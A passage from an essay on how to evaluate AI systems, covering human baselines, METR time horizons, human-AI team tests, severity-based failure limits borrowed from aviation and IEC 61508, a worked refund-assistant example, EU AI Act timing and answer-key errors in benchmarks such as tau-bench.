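The figure includes fatal crashes, but the study covered too few miles to assess deaths separately. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to cause less than one death over the distance Waymo studied. The average human driver is also a debatable standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Beating that average would reduce harm on today's roads, but a regulator might still want self-driving cars to match a sober, attentive driver, and crash data can't settle which standard to require.

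For some jobs, matching human reliability isn't enough. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. Even at the lower rate, a clerk who processes a thousand simple refunds has less than a 1% chance of making no mistakes. Organisations accept this because colleagues check each other's work and because one clerk can process only so many refunds. A system with the same error rate might handle a hundred times the volume, and might repeat one mistake across every similar case before anyone noticed. In that situation, the target should be based on how much harm the organisation can tolerate.

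For other jobs, human performance is an irrelevant standard. People don't predict protein structures by eye, so beating them at it would prove very little. Ying and colleagues put weather forecasting in the same group. The useful comparison for these jobs is with the best existing method.

### Exams written for people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that a professional exam is a poor human baseline, even though it comes with thousands of candidates and a published pass mark. They compare giving such a test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

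Their argument rests on how psychologists build tests. A trait such as extraversion or legal skill can't be observed directly, so test makers write questions whose answers should vary with it, try them out on a sample of people and keep those that work. In a simple version, the score on question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the person's true level of the trait, αᵢ is a constant for that question, εᵢ is noise and λᵢ is the strength of the link between answer and trait. The test makers estimate these values from people. If a test is to mean the same thing for another group, members of both groups with the same ξ must have the same distribution of answers. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they check it before comparing, say, speakers of different languages. Sühr and colleagues say that researchers should check it before comparing people with models too, and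 that they rarely do.

A model can appear to have an ordinary human personality just by giving the same answer to every item on a personality test. Many of these tests contain pairs of opposed statements, such as one about being talkative and one about being quiet, and the scorer reverses the scores for the second kind. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything therefore scores 4 on half the items and 2 on the other half. Its average is 3, which is within the range of human averages on one standard test, 2.89 to 3.66.

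Knowledge exams are less fragile because they have answer keys, but they also rely on assumptions about the candidate. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that the assumptions behind human tests may be false for systems with very different abilities, such as memorising vast amounts of text or exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. A law student who passes the bar exam has probably not seen near-copies of every question and is unlikely to invent a precedent in court, so examiners have little need to test for either. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. A bar exam score would not reveal that kind of failure, though nothing suggests that such a score misled these lawyers.

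Mitchell's remedy is the control experiment. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, and a commission judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight, because it had been reading the questioner's face. Mitchell's group tested whether AI models were also getting right answers by an unintended method, using simple visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. When the models produced the right picture, the rule they gave matched the one the puzzle's makers intended about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

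That gap is a warning that a correct answer may rest on a pattern that won't hold elsewhere. It doesn't exactly measure bad reasoning, because some of the rules the makers didn't intend still fit all the examples. Scoring those rules as failures brings a little human-likeness back into the test.

Sühr and colleagues themselves present the best reply to their argument, which is that benchmarks can rank models dependably even if nobody knows what trait they measure. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and another well-known image benchmark from scratch, the models' accuracy fell but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a defence of leaderboards, but they answer that the ranking is stable only among models trained on the same data, so a comparison between a model and people may not carry over from one task to the next.

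A simpler defence is that a buyer may not care about legal skill as a trait and may only want to know how often a system answers certain legal questions correctly. For that purpose, an exam is just a set of questions with an answer key. The percentage correct on fresh questions is fair evidence about similar questions, but it becomes misleading when someone converts it into a percentile among human candidates and infers that the system could do a lawyer's job. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) took a similar view of intelligence tests. Developers who have seen the type of problem can write a program that solves it, as one did for analogy puzzles in the 1960s, so Chollet recommended adopting psychologists' methods of test design but not their tests.

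### Human time as a unit of difficulty

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's time, not to how long the model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

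METR's suite of 228 tasks, introduced in January 2026, covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ranges from jobs of a few seconds to jobs of more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Where it has no reliable human time, someone estimates one. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

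p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Solving for t gives

t = h × 2^(−ln[p / (1 − p)] / β)

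If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. At 99% success the odds are 99 to 1, and ln 99 is about 4.6. That gives 7.7 halvings, so the 99% horizon is about a two-hundredth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours and 25 minutes and a 99% horizon of under four minutes.

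A model with a 12-hour 50% horizon therefore can't be depended on for anything close to a day and a half of work. The 99% figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on the curve's slope. If the 80% horizon were a tenth of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth, the same type of curve would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says they would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a fault, even a perfect model could never reach 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

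Recent time horizons are large and imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times were guesses. By May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to the update's title, capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at tasks requiring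 judgement than at coding.

The choice of curve matters too. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new scores were strictly better. This happened because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit odd failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty.

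Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some tasks are even easy for people but hard for AI, which is why Humanity's First Exam can use such tasks to test AI systems.

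How METR handles failed human attempts also affects the results. It averages only the times of people who succeeded, so a task that most people failed can look short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more robust than any single horizon, unless METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

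A model's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can also be far from 50%. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the whole result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected METR horizons at 80% success with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the projections 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap may arise because Naam uses horizons estimated from another index of model ability instead of METR's measurements. Still, a buyer should not convert a time horizon into hours of office work. The measure is better suited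 to comparing models over several years, during which ordinary benchmarks go from impossible to trivial.

### People as partners in the task

Many AI systems will never work alone. A doctor reads the summary or a programmer reviews the code, so what matters is how well the person and the system perform together. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly. The evaluator has to specify who takes part, what training they have, what the person and the system can each see and do, and how to score the result.

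Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a summary of the project, writes the team's performance with model i as

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The person alone scores fᵢ(0, L), the system alone scores fᵢ(K, 0), and the team scores fᵢ(K, L). Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 80 of 100 planted errors in a stack of contracts, the system alone finds 85, and the two together find 83. The reviewer has gained three, but the team does worse than the system by itself, perhaps because the reviewer dismissed some correct warnings. Only a test with all three conditions would show this. By varying L, the evaluator can also estimate what another ten minutes of the reviewer's time would be worth.

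Kulveit and colleagues make a similar proposal with a wider set of measures. They would measure the quality and speed of the work, the person's mental effort and learning, and whether the person relies on the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. They would also measure how well the person and the system communicate and recover from misunderstandings. For a first experiment, they suggest giving real problems from open-source software to people alone, to AI alone, and to people with AI, either working live or handing work back and forth.

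Studies suggest that how well people and AI perform together can't be predicted from how well each performs alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite work in which people and AI together assessed medical evidence more accurately than either did alone, and other work in which adding an AI teammate reduced coordination and trust. They also cite Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that making a system as accurate as possible on its own can make the team less effective, because people find it harder to tell when to trust it.

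Haupt and Brynjolfsson, and Kulveit and colleagues, also have a social aim. They want developers to build systems that help workers instead of replacing them, and they think tests of AI working alone encourage replacement. An evaluator can use their methods without sharing that aim, because someone buying a tool for employees needs to know whether the employees will do better with it.

Team tests are slow and expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing the costs. They cite Chatbot Arena to show that evaluators can recruit people in large numbers, although a vote for the nicer answer is much easier to collect than a measure of whether someone did a job well. They also suggest using simulated users for quick early checks, but warn that these probably underrepresent the tiredness, bias and variety of real people.

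A team score can also make a dangerous system look safe if careful participants keep catching its mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore keep standalone tests as the first of three stages, followed by trials with simulated users and then, for systems close to release, trials with real users. They give driverless cars as an example of a system that must be tested by itself, even though it will share the road with human drivers and human operators will monitor it. The same applies to any system whose human partner may be busy, tired or looking elsewhere when it fails.

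## Writing the target: task, conditions, failure rate and severity

An evaluator who doesn't want to judge a system by comparing it with people has to say what the system must do, in terms specific enough for a test result to contradict. Calling a refund assistant "reliable" is too vague for that. The evaluator could instead claim that it pays the wrong person or the wrong amount on at most one request in 10,000. If the assistant made 50 such payments in its first 10,000 requests, almost nobody could still believe the claim.

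To get from the first claim to the second, the evaluator has to specify the system's function, the operating conditions, the kinds of failure that matter, how often each is allowed to happen, and what the system must do when it can't succeed.

### Function and operating conditions

"Handle refunds well" is too vague to be a function. "Pay every refund the shop's written policy allows, to the card used for the order, and pay no others" is much better. To check the wording, the evaluator can give two people the same finished cases and see whether they agree on which ones succeeded. If they disagree about a pair of shoes the customer has worn once, the policy has a gap that the shop should fill before anyone tests the assistant.

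Aviation is a good model for specifying conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its guidance on the systems of large aircraft (*AC 25.1309-1B*), expects essential equipment to work during emergency procedures and throughout the normal operating envelope, which is the range of conditions given in the aircraft's flight manual. Manufacturers also have to consider external conditions that the aircraft will probably meet, such as turbulence and lightning, and internal ones, such as vibration and changes in electrical power. They don't have to consider external conditions more severe than those in existing standards and past practice.

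For a refund assistant, the external conditions might include misspelled order numbers, angry customers, and customers who lie. The internal ones might include a slow order database or a courier's tracking service that stops responding. The evaluator should also name the model version, because results for one version may not hold for the next.

A developer can make almost any claim true by narrowing the conditions enough. If the target covers only requests in English and a third of the shop's customers write in Polish, the assistant could meet the target and still fail many customers. The evaluator should report what share of real requests meets the stated conditions, and whoever writes the target should specify what the assistant must do with the others.

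### Setting limits by severity

The FAA sorts failures by their effects and allows the more serious ones less often. Its limits are average probabilities per flight hour:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
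| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

People often summarise the last row as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. However, the limit applies separately to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure comes from. If aircraft systems cause a tenth of accidents, the historical record works out at about four such accidents per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted to improve on that, so they set a target of less than one. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the target among them:

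10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The tenth and the 100 are round numbers, so the result is more of a convention than a measurement. But an evaluator can copy the method of deciding how much total harm is tolerable and dividing that amount among the ways the harm could happen.

The FAA intends the numbers to supplement engineering judgement, and says that meeting them is "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. Designers must also assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore use backup systems, keep systems apart so that one can't disable another, and give the crew warnings.

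### Safety integrity levels

Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions. One such function might close a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the most demanding. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text on the standard, gives these bands:

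| Level | Probability of failing when needed, for functions needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The same bands appear in IEC (1997), an early text of the standard, but later writers sometimes get them wrong. For example, Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability of less than 10⁻⁵. That is the lower limit of the SIL 4 band for rarely needed functions, and the IEC doesn't let designers assign a lower probability to any single electronic system.

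Engineers choose a level by working out how much they need to reduce a risk. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once every five years without protection, and the owner will tolerate this only once in 10,000 years. The protection has to cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single safety function could do this if it failed at most once in every 2,000 times it was needed, which is SIL 3. The owner could also combine a function that fails once in 100 times with another safeguard that fails once in 20 times, because

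1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

This multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. To treat them as independent, the IEC requires, among other conditions, that they work in different ways, use different technology, and share no parts or maintenance procedures whose failure could disable both. These conditions also matter when a person checks an AI system's work.

An AI system needs more than a low error rate in a test to earn a safety integrity level (SIL). The IEC accepts that engineers can calculate failure rates only for hardware, and that they have to guard against design and software faults through careful methods and judgement. A higher SIL therefore brings stricter rules for design and development as well as a lower permitted failure rate. When a language model misreads a refund policy, the error is more like a design fault than the failure of a worn-out part, since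 the model may repeat it on every similar request.

### Why a rare catastrophe needs its own limit

Engineers often express the risk of an event as its frequency multiplied by its consequences. For event i, Lundteigen writes this as

Riskᵢ = Fᵢ × Cᵢ

where Cᵢ covers a range of possible consequences. It is tempting to put a price on every consequence and add up the results, because that gives a single score, the average loss per request. But very different systems can have the same average loss. Suppose one refund assistant loses $20 on one request in 1,000, while another never makes a wrong payment but leaks the whole customer database once in 100 million requests, at a cost of $2 million. Both lose an average of two cents per request.

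At 10,000 requests a day, the first assistant costs the shop about $73,000 a year, which the shop can budget for. The second costs nothing in most years, but when it does fail, it might put the shop out of business. In a test of a million requests, the first would make about 1,000 wrong payments, while the second would have about a 99% chance of making no errors.

Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, finds a similar problem in the standard's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with the severity "of that harm". Ladkin is certain to get scratched eventually while cycling, and has a small chance of dying in a collision. Combining the certainty of harm with the severity of a scratch makes cycling look about as risky as using a screwdriver, while combining it with the severity of death makes cycling look like jumping off a tall building.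 The sensible approach is to give the scratch and the fatal collision separate probabilities.

A shop can still use average loss to choose between two assistants, but only after both have met a separate limit for each serious kind of failure.

### A worked example: the refund assistant

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 requests a day and the shop's policy allows 8,000 of them. The shop is worried about three kinds of failure. A wrong payment goes to the wrong person, is for the wrong amount, or breaks the policy. In a privacy breach, the assistant shows one customer's details to another. In a needless refusal, it turns down a refund that the policy allows. The limits below are illustrative.

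| Failure | Limit if the assistant acts alone | What that allows | Limit for the assistant if a person approves each payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 1 in 10,000 requests | 1 a day | 1 in 1,000 requests |
| Privacy breach | 1 in 10 million requests | 1 in 1,000 days | 1 in 10 million requests |
| Needless refusal | 1 in 100 valid requests | 80 a day | About 1 in 200 valid requests |

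A wrong-payment rate of one in 10,000 means about 365 wrong payments a year. The shop may well accept that if most are small and it can recover some of the money. The limit for privacy breaches is a thousand times stricter because the shop can't undo them.

The last column shows that human approval can loosen a limit, leave it unchanged or tighten it. If the reviewer catches 90% of wrong payments, the assistant can propose ten wrong payments a day and only one will go through. But a reviewer who sees only payments can't prevent a privacy breach in the assistant's messages to customers, so the privacy limit stays the same unless someone approves the messages as well. The reviewer will also reject some valid refunds by mistake. Rejecting one in 200 would add about 40 needless refusals a day, leaving the assistant about 40 of the 80 that the shop will tolerate.

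The 90% is also an assumption that the shop should check, for instance by mixing deliberately wrong refunds with real ones. Only about one proposed payment in 800 would be wrong, so the reviewer might stop looking carefully. A reviewer who reads only the assistant's summary of each case isn't an independent safeguard either, because an error in the summary will mislead the reviewer too. At 30 seconds each, approving 8,000 payments would take about 67 hours, a full day's work for more than eight people.

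A limit on the average failure rate also doesn't stop many failures from happening at once. An assistant could make no wrong payments for most of the year, then make 300 in one afternoon after a fraudster finds wording that works, and still meet its annual limit. The shop can guard against this by capping each refund and the total the assistant can pay in an hour. These caps work like the car airbag in Ladkin's discussion of safety functions, which makes injuries less severe but doesn't prevent the crash or make the car safe again. To reduce the risk of a large privacy breach, the shop can give the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's records.

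The target also has to specify what the assistant does when it can't tell whether a refund is valid. For example, it might have to pay nothing, pass the case to a person with a note of what it has checked, and tell the customer when to expect an answer. Stopping is safe here because the customer only has to wait. An aircraft's flight controls can't stop in mid-air, so their designers have to provide a way to keep flying after a failure.

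A system that does nothing would fully meet a target that only limits harm. An assistant that refused every request, for example, would never make a wrong payment and would probably never leak anyone's data. The limit on needless refusals rules it out, since it would turn down 8,000 valid requests a day when the shop tolerates 80. An assistant could stay within that limit by passing every request to a person, so the shop also needs a limit on handovers, perhaps 5% of requests.

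The finished target might read as follows. The named version of the assistant handles typed requests in English, with the live order records available. Under these conditions, it makes wrong payments on no more than one request in 10,000, breaches privacy on no more than one in 10 million, and needlessly refuses no more than one valid request in 100. It passes no more than one request in 20 to a person, and it pays nothing when it is unsure. A test could show any of these claims to be false, but showing that the assistant meets the privacy limit would take an enormous number of trials because that limit is so low.

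### Where a target is hard to write

Refunds are an easy case because the shop has a policy that settles most questions. If a manager asks an agent for a report on whether the company should open a branch in Leeds, nobody can write the correct report beforehand. An evaluator can still set limits on failures that would spoil any such report, such as invented sales figures or confidential data sent to an outside service. A report could avoid all of these and still be useless, so someone has to judge its overall quality. The target should say who will do that and what they will look for, and shouldn't present that person's judgment as a measured failure rate.

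Different people may also want different limits. The shop loses money on wrong payments, while customers suffer most from needless refusals and privacy breaches. If the shop sets all three limits by its own costs, it will probably make the two that protect customers too loose. IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable given the "current values of society", and Ladkin points out that the definition leaves open whose acceptance counts. Germany had more than 5,000 road deaths a year at the time, yet people kept driving. If driving shows that they accept the risk, then roads in Germany and every other country are safe by definition, however many people die on them. An evaluator can't settle this by calculation, but can at least record who chose each limit and who is harmed when the system fails.

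The same mistake can do very different amounts of harm. Showing a stranger a customer's shoe size is embarrassing at most, but showing a violent former partner the customer's new address could be fatal. The FAA's definition of a failure condition takes into account the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. The shop could likewise treat releasing an address as a separate and more serious failure than releasing an order's contents.

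Some dangerous conditions will be missing from the list because nobody has thought of them. Ladkin uses a railway level crossing to show why this is hard to avoid. At the start of the project, engineers can foresee that a train might arrive while the barrier is up. They can't ask what happens if someone cuts the cable between the train sensor and the processor until they have a design with a cable in it. Later they will have to consider faults in the program code, and then faults in the tool that turns the code into machine instructions. The standard's safety life cycle has a single stage for analysing hazards, with a note that more than one analysis may be necessary, but Ladkin argues that further analyses are inevitable.

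AI agents have the same problem whenever their owners give them a new tool. If an assistant that could only issue refunds is now able to change delivery addresses, a fraudster can try to use it to redirect someone else's parcel. The shop should review its list of failures each time it adds a tool. It can also forbid every action that it hasn't explicitly allowed, so that any unforeseen action counts as a failure.

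### Precise targets can still be wrong

One argument for such targets is that their units mean something to the people who use them. On an ordinary benchmark, the size of a gain depends on which tasks the designers included. If half the questions in a test of refund assistants are about lost parcels, learning one rule about lost parcels could raise a system's score by 50 points, while an equally useful rule about damaged goods might raise it by two. The benchmark may still rank systems roughly correctly, but a ten-point gain has no fixed meaning.

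If the number of wrong payments per 10,000 test requests halves, the shop can expect half as many payments to go wrong in real use, and it can work out what that is worth. This is true only if the test requests resemble the real ones, including how common each kind is. Otherwise the result is an arbitrary percentage, even if the evaluator reports it as wrong payments per 10,000 requests.

One objection is that a precise target can still be the wrong one. A limit on the number of wrong payments treats a $5 error and a $5,000 error as equal, so an assistant could improve its score while losing more money. If the refund policy itself breaks consumer law, an assistant that follows it perfectly will also break the law. Developers may also learn to meet a target without serving its purpose. Safety engineers know that their own numbers are incomplete. Lundteigen warns that the failure probabilities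 used with SILs leave out some types of failure and depend on uncertain data and assumptions.

These objections are serious, and they apply to a shop that watches only the wrong-payment rate. But an unspecified claim of reliability can be wrong in all the same ways without anyone noticing, so the objections are not a reason to go back to one. A manager who reads the written target can see that it sets no limit on the size of an error and ask for one. The manager can also read a sample of ordinary cases from time to time to look for harm that none of the limits cover.

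### What the law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems that achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that perform consistently throughout their working life. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and which metrics the developer used. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggested methods include backups and fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against anything that disrupts performance.

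Article 15 contains no numbers. Article 9 of the same law comes closer to the approach described here, because it requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined beforehand. The thresholds have to suit the system's purpose, but the developer chooses them.

These rules don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The amendment also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, but the Commission can set requirements for such AI under separate legislation. A shop's refund assistant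 would probably not count as high-risk.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the subjects of the standards the Commission has requested from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission has formally recognised a standard, regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The work has been so slow that CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let drafts skip the final formal vote if the earlier public consultation goes well. In that case, comments from the consultation will have to wait for the next version.

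In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a summary from Luxembourg, listed the quality management standard, EN 18286, as published. The standards on risk management, human oversight and most other subjects were still drafts, and the main list had no general standard for accuracy or robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 for the accuracy part, and DIN gives the same date for the robustness part. The accuracy standard will contain concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to set limits on wrong diagnoses or wrong payments.

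In the United States, NIST's guidance on these questions is voluntary. Its 2023 AI risk management framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. The framework does not set a maximum failure rate, and neither does NIST's July 2025 outline for a general standard on testing and evaluating AI or its 2026 draft guidance on benchmarks. In both the United States and Europe, then, the developer or the buyer still has to choose the maximum and defend it.

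## Deciding what counts as a correct result

The shop's target allows one wrong payment in 10,000 requests. To test whether the system meets it, the evaluator has to decide consistently which payments were wrong. The evaluator can use seven main sources of ground truth, but passing a check against any one of them shows something narrower than "the system got it right".

| Source of ground truth | What a pass certifies | How it goes wrong |
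|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer key | The answer matches the stored one | The stored answer is wrong, or other answers are also right |
| Software tests | The program behaves as expected on the inputs the tests try | The tests miss faults, or demand details nobody asked for |
| A database's final state | The system left the records as they should be | The reference copy is wrong, or the harm was in what the system told the customer |
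| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement doesn't say what people meant |
| A later event | The forecast fitted what happened | Answers arrive slowly, and luck affects them |
| Expert rubric | Qualified people think the work meets listed criteria | Experts disagree, or the list leaves out something important |
| Model judge | Another model rates the work as meeting the criteria | The judge makes mistakes, perhaps the same ones as the system |

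Evaluators often combine several of these methods. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in an airline's or shop's database. The test compares the final database with a reference copy, which catches an agent that says it has cancelled a flight but hasn't. The database can't show whether the agent gave the customer the right information, so some tasks also check the reply for specific text.

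*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes how such a check went wrong in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer asked to cancel two flight reservations and wanted to know the total cost of any others. The two that remained cost $402 and $306. The agent correctly answered $708 and left the database in the right state, but it failed because the key required the reply to contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

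### Errors in the key

Errors like this can change a benchmark's results considerably. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) corrected 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. In one task, the answer key had the agent send a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Another key charged a customer for two bags that should have been free. Many instructions were also too vague. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the key accepts only one of them.

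Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these faults held airline scores to about 70% at most. They corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and ran three models on both versions:

| Model | Original 50 tasks | Corrected 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The original gaps were small enough that chance could explain the order, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 33 points.

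Cuadron and colleagues were also using the benchmark to test their own method, so it helps that another group reached a similar count before learning of theirs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the agents' average chance of completing a task on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

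Rabanser and colleagues dropped Cuadron's 24 faulty tasks and kept the other 26. Princeton University publishes results for 13 agents on each of the full and reduced sets. Accuracy averages 44.4% in *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which covers all 50 tasks, and 62.0% in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The best score rises from 58.8% to 83.1%. Dropping tasks is easier than repairing them, but it leaves a small test. Some of the rise may also be because the faulty tasks were harder.

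Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve the agents' consistency scores. This makes sense because an agent that always follows the policy will fail every attempt at a task whose answer key contradicts the policy, and failing every attempt earns a full consistency score.

### Why a few wrong labels hide rare failures

Suppose 5% of the answers in a 1,000-question key are wrong. A flawless system will disagree with all 50 of them and score 95%. More generally, if a system's true accuracy is a and the share of wrong labels is e, its expected score is

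S = a(1 − e)

provided that its own mistakes never happen to match a wrong label. A system that fails once in 100 questions would score 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. It would have about 60 failures on the test, and the key would be to blame for 50 of them.

Evaluators usually have only a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. If the share could be anywhere from 4% to 6%, a score of 94% is consistent with a system that never fails and with one that fails about once in 50 questions. An evaluator who knew that the share was exactly 5% might be able to detect the difference between 95% and 94%. A score well above 95% wouldn't show that the system was reliable either, because the system would have to be reproducing some of the wrong labels, perhaps because the answers had leaked into its training data.

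The shop's target requires a much more accurate answer key. If one label in 1,000 were wrong, a test of 10,000 requests would contain about ten false failures, and the target allows only one real failure in that many requests.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tried to remove this noise from samples of 15 older benchmarks. Developers had largely stopped using many of these because models scored around 90% to 95%, and people assumed that the remaining errors came from flaws in the benchmarks. The researchers gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

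Researchers removed 26 questions from a 300-question sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and corrected another. The average model's errors fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3. One SVAMP question says that you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags you had, but the answer key listed 2.

The assumption about old benchmarks was therefore about half right for GSM8K and mostly right for SVAMP. But real failures remained, and some followed a pattern. When a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 students, it correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake about 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. On the original benchmark, an evaluator could easily have dismissed the mistake as noise. The models in the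 study date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not make this mistake.

### Auditing a key

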